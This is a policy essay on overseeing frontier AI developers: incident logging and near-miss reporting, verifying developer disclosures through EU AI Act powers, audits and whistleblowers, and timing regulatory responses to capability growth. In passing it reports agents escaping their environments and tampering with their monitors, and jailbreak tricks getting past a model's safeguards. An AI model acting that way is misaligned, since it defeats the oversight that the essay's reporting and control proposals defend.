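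The recommendation on data seems the easiest to justify. People can accept it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and most of the other recommendations would achieve little without the data. METR's experience suggests keeping at least complete transcripts, the time of every action, messages between agents, the instructions, and the model itself, with the logs stored out of the agents' reach. Developers could keep this themselves until an official asked for it, which would limit the risk to trade secrets. Storage would cost much less than running the agents. A rule might require developers to keep ordinary logs for a year, say, and longer once someone suspects an incident.

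Near misses are more difficult because the number of reports depends on how a near miss is defined. If every action that a monitor blocks were a near miss, Anthropic's monitor alone would have produced more than 21,000 reports in August 2026. Officials would not have time to read them and might miss the few important ones. A narrower rule could require an individual report when an agent leaves the environment it was supposed to stay in or tampers with the systems that monitor it. The June events at OpenAI would have qualified. Developers could report everything else as quarterly totals.

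Reporting rules should similarly distinguish between simulated and real incidents during tests. A developer that builds a simulated bank to see whether its agent will steal from it should not have to report the theft. If the agent reaches a real bank during the test, the developer should have to report it as it would outside a test. SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception follows roughly this logic, but the law applies it only within an already very narrow category of incidents.

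### What aviation shows

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

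The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by supporting a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA was a better recipient than the FAA because it had no power to suspend a pilot's licence. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

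The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and at least two analysts read each one to look for urgent hazards. This partly answers the worry about over-reporting, since large numbers of reports are manageable if a government pays for expert readers. California has given the task to a disaster-response agency. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the agency's portal, which accepts reports from developers and the public. If the agency has no specialists to sort these reports, a broader duty to report could increase their number and make incidents harder to understand.

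Aviation offers less support for GovAI's recommendation to make near-miss reporting compulsory, because the NASA system is voluntary. That probably explains much of its success, since people who choose to report have little reason to be vague. But aviation also has compulsory reporting. US operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, and European law gives pilots and others 72 hours to report listed types of dangerous occurrence. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining compulsory and voluntary channels after comparing other sectors.

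A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting suits AI as well, though mandatory reporting should play a larger role than in aviation. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, and each has a personal interest in safer flying and in a waiver of penalties. Frontier developers are too few for anonymity to protect them much, and a manager deciding whether to report has a commercial reason to stay silent. Voluntary reports would still be useful from individual employees and for minor events.

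Legal exposure is a serious objection to any wider duty to report. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and a company facing an investigation has reason to say as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues had already proposed safe harbours for this reason. The aviation waiver suggests how to limit them. A company could avoid a fine for an unintentional failure that it reported promptly, but not if it had acted recklessly, hidden the event or deleted its logs.

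Victims' lawsuits need a separate rule. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but allows the use of the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let an investigator write candidly about causes while leaving a company like Hugging Face free to sue using its own logs and the developer's. This would reassure developers less than full immunity, but that seems acceptable because full immunity would make outsiders bear the losses from a developer's mistakes.

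Reporting deadlines can also be less demanding than they seem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer still trying to stop an incident could send a simple notice first and a thorough report after resolving it. They would also let developers combine some reports and remove identifying details. This would greatly reduce the pressure on engineers in the first days, and officials could use the short notices to decide which incidents deserve a full investigation.

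The last step, sharing the lessons, has a weak legal basis. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share them routinely across the industry. The leading companies have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they implement or use this agreement. California's yearly summary will combine incidents and leave out names. If a developer reported a dangerous fault in February 2027, other developers might not read about it in the summary until January 2028, whereas TWA would have needed its warning within six weeks.

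## Checking whether the records are complete and true

An official who receives a report about a model or an incident still has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered only 20% of the questions on a test of how to grow dangerous viruses, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The official has to find out:

- whether the record is complete, because the developer may have left out a second test on which the model scored 60%
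- whether it is accurate, because the 20% may come from software that crashed halfway through
- whether it supports the conclusion, because even a full and truthful record doesn't show that the model is safe if the test skipped the steps that novices find hardest

A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others, though it can easily seem to. The table shows what each kind of check can establish.

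| Way of checking | Complete? | Accurate? | Supports the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring published documents | Shows which topics a company leaves out | No | No |
| Formal request for documents | Only if officials know what to ask for | Penalties discourage false answers | Gives officials material to judge |
| Testing the model | No | Yes, for the results that testers can repeat | Partly |
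| Audit | Yes, within what the auditor may read | Yes, if the auditor compares documents with raw logs | Only if the auditor has to give an opinion on it |
| Review by outside experts | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, since staff know what is missing | Often | Sometimes |

### Scoring what companies publish

The simplest check is to score a company's published documents against a list, which anyone can do without permission. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies this way on 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as disclosing the training compute or having a published whistleblower policy. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then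 object or add information, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but the 17-point fall exaggerates the change. Only nine of the 13 companies were in the index in both years. The paper gives figures for eight of them, which fell by an average of just under 6 points, with changes ranging from a fall of 37 for Mistral to a rise of 31 for IBM. It describes the ninth, AI21 Labs, as slightly down. Most of the remaining drop comes from changes in the companies covered, including the addition of four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged about 22.

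Even the 6 points are hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by saying its model could do "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the fall each of these changes explains.

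Individual disclosures are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of its chips, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type. Some companies did become less open, but the averages don't show by how much.

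The most useful results for a regulator are about whether outsiders can check the companies' tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in its training data. Outsiders can therefore usually learn that a company ran a test, but rarely whether the result is right.

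*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly graded 12 frontier AI frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding, and the assessment was done at SaferAI, whose researchers had helped to develop that standard. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience does not fully explain the low scores.

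The vagueness of the companies' commitments matters more than the scores. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". None scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but an official would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something.

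Scores also depend heavily on what the scorers ask. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang had three language models search for and grade public documentation on 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total. They gave xAI about 80%, although xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index. One reason is that the Atlas allots 45% of its marks to risks and safety tests, whereas the index has 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs, about which xAI discloses very little. The two also covered different xAI models. The language models may also have given scores that were too high. Wan and colleagues found that an AI agent for gathering information caught many things people had missed but also returned material that only looked relevant.

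The Atlas still points to a gap worth investigating. Its 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available for documenting deceptive behaviour.

Documentation can contain almost no useful information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or a failure that someone could reproduce.

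None of these studies can show that a disclosure is true. IBM earned a point in the index by stating that its model cost about $10 million, and would have earned the same point even if the real figure had been $30 million. A company that invents a complete set of documents could outscore one that honestly leaves gaps. Stelling and colleagues likewise acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Scores are most useful for deciding where to look first, such as a subject that nearly every company leaves blank.

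### What the EU can demand

Checking the truth of a document usually takes access that a company would rather not give. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers that form a rough sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying.
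2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

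The maximum fine is €600 million (3% of turnover) for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million (15%) for one with a turnover of €100 million, so the rule can be much harsher on a small developer.

The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a request without going through every step or testing the model. This gives the first step some force, because a company risks a fine for a false statement to the AI Office that it may not risk for one in a blog post.

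In the virus example, officials could first ask for every biology test the developer had run and for the transcripts. If the transcripts were missing or confusing, officials could test the model themselves. If it scored 55%, they would know that the reported 20% was a poor guide to the model's ability, but they would still have to decide whether 55% was dangerous. Article 92 is most useful for checking whether results are accurate, because judging the conclusions drawn from them takes expertise that a law can't supply.

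The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a provider's practices with it, "a first tool of choice", and says this didn't change in August. Talks are quick and let engineers explain things that a form wouldn't cover. But the public can't see what officials asked or what they accepted, so it is hard to tell whether a dialogue was productive or officials were too lenient.

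Mondaq describes a further power to inspect premises and interview people. This power applies to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not to models themselves. Officials investigating only a model have to rely mainly on documents and tests.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month. According to Mondaq, it sent one set of requests to developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks, asking for the summaries and an account of how the companies complied with copyright law. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives more than 30 as the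 total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies received the security questions.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the security questions covered protection against model theft, the access given to outside evaluators and what developers did about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is particularly good because a company can hire an excellent evaluator and ignore the advice. But a developer could list only the recommendations it accepted, so officials would need the evaluators' own copies of their reports to notice what was missing. Officials can check other records against outside sources too. A cloud company's bills can confirm how much computing a developer rented, and a customer's logs can confirm when an agent entered its systems.

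The requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents providers and deals with the AI Office. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may be where the later date comes from.

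The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about whether it has to answer. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But providers of general-purpose models risk a fine if they ignore a request under Article 91.

The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September but did not name the recipients. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it. The Commission would not say which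 versions of the models involved in recent incidents were available in the EU, which matters because its powers are clearest for models on the EU market.

Coverage up to early December 2026 reports no fine or formal finding from these requests. The AI Office has shown that it is willing to request information, but not yet how it will respond to an inadequate answer.

### Independent audits and who pays for them

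An auditor can read documents that the public can't, compare them with the raw logs and report whether they match. In the yearly audits that begin in Illinois in 2028, auditors will be able to use the unredacted documents to check whether a published summary fairly represents the evidence behind it.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor is asked to check. If the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. For example, if the framework only commits the developer to consider pausing, the developer could consider it, decide to continue, and still pass.

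An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh one may lose the client. A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied this problem among private auditors whom factories had to hire to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

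A state could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee, paying auditors from a common fund and repeating a sample of their checks. Random assignment would be harder because few people can audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or hope to. Assigning an auditor for a fixed term of several years might work better, since the developer could not dismiss the auditor after a critical report.

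California legislators have considered two bills about the auditors themselves, described here in their 2025 versions. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This was a modest but sensible step, since otherwise anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Developers would want the certificate, so the state would not have to force them to accept a check. But they might look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person might find it harder to win damages because of a certificate the developer had paid for. The state would have to watch the certifiers closely and withdraw its approval from careless ones.

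The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could withhold unfavourable audit findings without breaking any law.

### Government testers, METR and embedded evaluators

Outsiders who run their own tests don't have to trust the developer's scores. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested models before release, and neither depends on developers for income. In November 2024 they published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI, then under another name, found that publicly known tricks could get around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, though a developer might well have described the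 same safeguards as working.

Both bodies still need an invitation to test an unreleased model, but anyone can test a model that the developer has put online for download. CAISI tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025 and published unflattering results without seeking the company's consent. The capabilities of open models are therefore easier to check, even when their developers disclose little about how they made them.

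Testing a model does not show whether a developer reasoned well about the results. METR's reviews of company risk reports come closer to showing this. When METR questioned whether Anthropic's July 2026 models were still below a warning threshold, METR and Anthropic had access to much the same evidence but disagreed about what it showed. Officials who read only Anthropic's report could have missed the disagreement.

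An evaluator who works inside a company for months could learn more by watching how staff choose tests, asking why a planned experiment disappeared and seeing results that never reach a report. METR's discovery of Anthropic's three unreleased models gave some idea of what longer access can reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

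The table compares the arrangements. The entry on embedded evaluators is the least certain because so much depends on the contract.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Who pays | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Documents and models, by legal right | Public authority | Public budget | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Unreleased models if the developer agrees; open models freely | Public bodies, but they need developers' cooperation | Public budget | The institutes, usually without sensitive details |
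| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted framework and transparency reports | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Probably the developer | The developer can redact the report before the state sees it, under the engrossed bill |
| METR's reviews | Whatever the company agrees to share | Takes no money from developers, but needs to be invited back | Mostly philanthropy, plus free computing credits | METR, after the company's redactions |
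| Embedded evaluators | Possibly staff, systems and unfinished work | At risk from friendships and hopes of a job | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Companies have good reasons to redact, but a company that removes the evidence behind a criticism can make the critic look unreasonable. A contract could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator publish a statement, which the company can't change, on whether the redacted material would alter a reader's view of the conclusion. The statement would not have to reveal that material. A regulator could receive unredacted copies.

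Embedded evaluators also need a right to stay. If a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has to consider how its reports will affect its future access. A fixed term would help, as would requiring the company to tell the regulator why it ended the arrangement early.

### Whistleblowers

The checks described so far can all miss a record that nobody outside the company knows about. An employee may know that a test existed, that a manager cancelled it, or that the published score came from the third attempt. Whistleblowers are therefore especially useful for checking whether the records are complete.

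Companies can discourage former employees from speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition after journalists reported it. An official relying on former employees for information would have heard less than they knew, and might have taken their silence for approval.

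SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Critics say the protection is too narrow because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out most engineers, as well as contractors, who may do some of the testing.

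Suppose an engineer who maintains computer clusters notices that colleagues have deleted the records of failed safety tests. She is not responsible for assessing safety risks, so SB 53 doesn't protect her. A general California law protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the authorities, but SB 53 contains no general duty to keep test records, so the deletion may not be a violation. She could have important evidence and no clear protection if she reports it. Legislators could close most of this gap by protecting anyone working for a developer, under any kind of contract, who reports a serious danger in good faith.

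One argument for a narrower rule is that a company with thousands of staff might receive many complaints from people who misunderstood what they saw. Another is that some employees might use a safety complaint to delay being dismissed for poor work. But the person best placed to notice missing records may be whoever runs the servers. Officials can't follow up a report that an employee was afraid to make, and discarding a mistaken one takes them fairly little effort.

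Mätzler notes that the AI Office has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. EU law protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and former staff. But its protection is probably weaker in practice for someone who works in San Francisco, where many frontier developers are based, because an employer there can dismiss them under American law.

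Downstream providers can help too. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model uses that model every day and may notice that it doesn't behave as the documentation describes. Under the AI Act, the company can complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal request for information. But the company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on, so an anonymous channel would be useful here as well.

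### When a check gives false assurance

Checks can do harm when people believe they cover more than they do. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the German payments company Wirecard and approved its accounts for years. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Investors had taken EY's approval as evidence that the money was there, and some had dismissed journalists who said otherwise. They might have been more careful without the audits.

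Accurate claims about AI developers and their models could mislead readers about safety in many ways. A developer could truthfully say that an outside group had evaluated its model, although the group had only three days and an early version. A government institute could test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and readers could assume the institute had also approved the model's safety in biology. A developer could advertise a high transparency score, and readers could take it as evidence that its models are safe.

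The UK institute's refusal to declare any system "safe" is a sensible precaution. Evaluators could also state in the first paragraph of their reports what they did not check. If they had no access to the training data, or the company chose which transcripts they saw, readers need to know that before reading the conclusion. Regulators could also require developers to quote this statement whenever they mention the evaluation in public.

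An understaffed regulator is more likely to be falsely reassured, because its officials may file reports they have no time to question. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

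If ten developers each updated reports on three models twice a year, the AI Office would receive 60 reports a year. If two officials spent four weeks on each, reading them would take roughly 11 full-time staff. Testing the claims in them would take far more work, because officials would have to build the tests, run them and find out why any failed. A regulator could probably read every report but test only some of the claims, and it should choose some of those at random so that no developer can be sure of avoiding a test.

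### Recording the decisions as well as the results

Much of a safety conclusion rests on judgment rather than measurement. Someone at the company decided that 20% on the virus test was low enough, that two weeks of testing were sufficient and that a failed run was a software fault. Another developer could see the same results and decide to wait. If the company records only the results, an outsider can check all of them but can't tell why the company released the model.

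Dates are especially useful because they can show whether a developer changed a limit after seeing a result. Suppose a developer decided in January that a score above 15% would require extra safeguards, saw a score of 20% in March and raised the limit to 25% a week later. It might have had a good reason, such as discovering that some of the questions were trivial. But a report that gave only the score and the new limit would look reassuring because it would omit the change. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation without a log of the changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to explain material changes to a published framework, but many choices about testing are too detailed to appear in one.

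A useful record of a decision could fit on a page. It would include who made the decision, the date and the evidence they had. It would also list the tests that staff had requested but not received, the people who disagreed and what would change the decision. An auditor could then compare the page with the test logs and interview those who disagreed.

Developers can reasonably object that staff will argue less frankly if a regulator or a court may later read what they said. Some would hold the real discussion off the record and write the official account afterwards with legal risk in mind. Requiring only a short record of major decisions, and not drafts or ordinary messages, would reduce this problem. The same problem arises with minutes of board meetings, which companies have long had to keep. Auditors could check file creation dates to look for records written after the event, and an employee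 whose dissent was left out could report that specific omission.

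## How regulators use records to respond to new capabilities

Once officials trust a record, they have to decide how to respond. Suppose a developer reports in January that its best unreleased model completed 2 of 10 simulated attacks on company networks, and reports 6 of 10 in April. Officials can notice the change only if the developer used the same test both times. They then have to work out what caused it. The developer may have trained a better model or given the old one better software, much as two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Attackers could exploit the new ability in either case, but a better model is stronger evidence about what is coming next.

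If the law already requires a developer to restrict access to any model that completes at least 5 of the 10 attacks, officials can order the restriction the day they learn that a model has completed 6. Without such a rule, they first have to argue about whether completing 6 is dangerous, what to demand, and whether they have the power to demand it.

### Deciding on the response in advance

Agreeing on the threshold and the response in advance saves time when a result arrives, because people have already argued about both. Those arguments may also be fairer, since nobody yet knows whose model will cross the threshold or how much a delay would cost.

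American banking law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels. Congress added these triggers in 1991 because regulators had often let insolvent lenders stay open during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s while their losses grew. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to put it into receivership. The triggers did not prevent heavy losses after 2008, partly because a bank's reported capital tends to fall only after its loans have gone bad. A capability score can also arrive late, and its margin of error is usually much wider than that of a capital ratio.

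A fixed response can lock in a mistake if the measure it relies on stops tracking the danger, which is starting to happen with training compute. The response itself can also be wrong. For example, a law barring the release of any model that is very good at finding software flaws would keep the model from people who want to attack hospitals, but also from the engineers who could use it to repair the hospitals' software first. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier models before powerful offensive abilities become widespread. If officials enforced the ban promptly, defenders could lose that period.

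It therefore makes sense to automate responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra tests or monthly instead of quarterly reports. For a drastic response such as withdrawing a product, crossing the threshold could instead require officials to decide within, say, 30 days whether to act, and to give written reasons. Officials would still use their judgement, but they could not delay the decision indefinitely.

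### How much can change between reports

If a measure doubles every *T* months and the regulator looks at it every *L* months, it grows between looks by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

The table gives the result for two doubling times. Four months is the recent estimate for METR's time horizons, and seven months is roughly METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Time between looks | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
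|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A regulator can also set how often it checks by deciding how much growth it is willing to miss between checks. If the doubling time is T months, keeping that growth below a factor of *g* requires a check at least every T × log₂(g) months. With a doubling time of four months and a limit of 1.5, the regulator would have to check every 2.3 months, so even quarterly reports would be slightly too infrequent.

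The interval should include the time officials need to respond. If they take two months to read a quarterly report and act on it, up to five months can pass between a change and the response, and the measure could grow 2.4 times in that period. The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), it issued an interim update in October 2025, arguing that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

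Risk does not grow in proportion to a test measure, so a model whose time horizon rises from one hour to eight does not become eight times as dangerous. On the curve from METR's data for Claude Opus 4.5, this rise would increase the chance of completing a 20-hour task from about 15% to 37%, a factor of about 2.5. The risk also depends on how many people have access to the model, whether any of them want to do harm, and how well potential victims have protected themselves. It could rise less than the test measure if defenders also improve, or more if, for example, a model becomes reliable enough for a criminal to stop hiring experts.

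The formula is useful for planning regular reports but not for setting deadlines for reporting incidents. An agent inside a hospital's computers can do damage within hours, regardless of how fast capabilities are growing.

### Two warnings about cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends.

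An official who planned yearly reviews using the first estimate would have expected the length to grow by a factor of 2.8 between reviews. Under the second estimate, it would grow by a factor of 5.9. One unusually good model can cause a jump, so a few results above a trend do not prove that the trend has become steeper. But proof could take most of a year. A regulator could decide in advance that if two successive models exceed the expected range, it will halve the time between reviews until it understands why. If the jump is a fluke, it will have lost little by reviewing more often.

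The Institute noticed that the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 and published its measurements, but it is a research body and cannot give developers orders. No law required developers to do anything differently in response, and both ministers and companies could ignore the warning.

OpenAI set some of its responses to new capabilities in advance. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and restricted access to its cyber capabilities. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had paused some internal work on Astra in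 August until it had stronger security. According to Lehane, OpenAI began monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

The two classifications were seven months apart. An official who checked the records only once a year, in January, would have seen OpenAI go from below High to Critical in a single step.

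In this case, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and chose the restrictions. SB 53 gave the decision some legal backing because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But OpenAI can change its framework, and The Next Web reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules. The April 2025 version of the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

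OpenAI seems to have acted fairly quickly. But if it had rated Astra only High, no official in California would routinely have had the evidence to disagree. Lehane himself says frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks, and he wants democratically accountable standards to replace them.

### How the EU can revise its thresholds

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission respond to new capabilities in several ways without a new law. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, which are rules it makes to update the details of a law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states normally have three months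 to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

Even six months would be much faster than ordinary legislation, though a measure that doubles every four months would grow 2.8 times in that time. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act still uses the original threshold. The Commission's power to add benchmarks may prove more useful than its power to change the threshold, since compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. But the Commission would have to keep replacing benchmarks as models saturated them, as GPT-6 Astra did with ARC-AGI-3.

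The European Commission can also respond to a single model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but *Article 52* requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. A provider with poor records would therefore find it hard to avoid the extra duties.

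For a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It then applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* shows that these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act.

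Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, and its documentation shows that the model can work for days without help. The panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model as having systemic risk. The company would then have the same extra duties as the makers of larger models.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* explains that a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. That seems a sensible way to correct mistakes. A model that was exceptional when it was designated may also be ordinary six months later, although a dangerous ability is still dangerous when other models have it too.

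Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is more a stand-in for uncertainty than a concrete threshold, and that private companies are left to make key decisions about what it covers. The vagueness is partly useful, because a precise definition written in 2024 could have missed abilities that appeared in 2026. But Carey's point about private decisions is persuasive, since the Code of Practice lets developers define their own risk tiers. The Commission could limit this discretion by publishing examples of results it would consider unacceptable.

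### Using developers' forecasts

Officials can compare the date in a developer's EU framework for reaching the next risk tier with the time they need to prepare.

Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within three months and a 50% chance within eight. The AI Office needs six months to hire specialists and build a suitable test. Even if it starts immediately, there is a 20% to 50% chance that the model will reach the tier before the test is ready, and if it waits until the developer is confident, the test will almost certainly be late.

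Developers may have reasons to skew these forecasts, since a late date attracts less attention from regulators and an early one may impress investors. Forecasters without such motives also make mistakes, as Cotra did when she underestimated METR's time horizons. The AI Office should therefore keep every forecast and compare it with what happened. If one company's models have repeatedly arrived three months earlier than forecast, officials can start preparing three months sooner next time.

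Developers have to reassess their frameworks only once a year unless something prompts them to do it earlier, so a forecast could be many months old. An official who relies on a forecast should ask whether the developer still believes it.

### What California will review from 2027

California's review of its definitions is slower than the EU's procedures because the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, which can ignore its recommendations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update certain definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists three of them: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

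When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the department's review as a way to recommend "appropriate updates to the law". That description was generous, because the review is required to cover only the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach, are not among them. The department could still mention the problem, but it doesn't have to.

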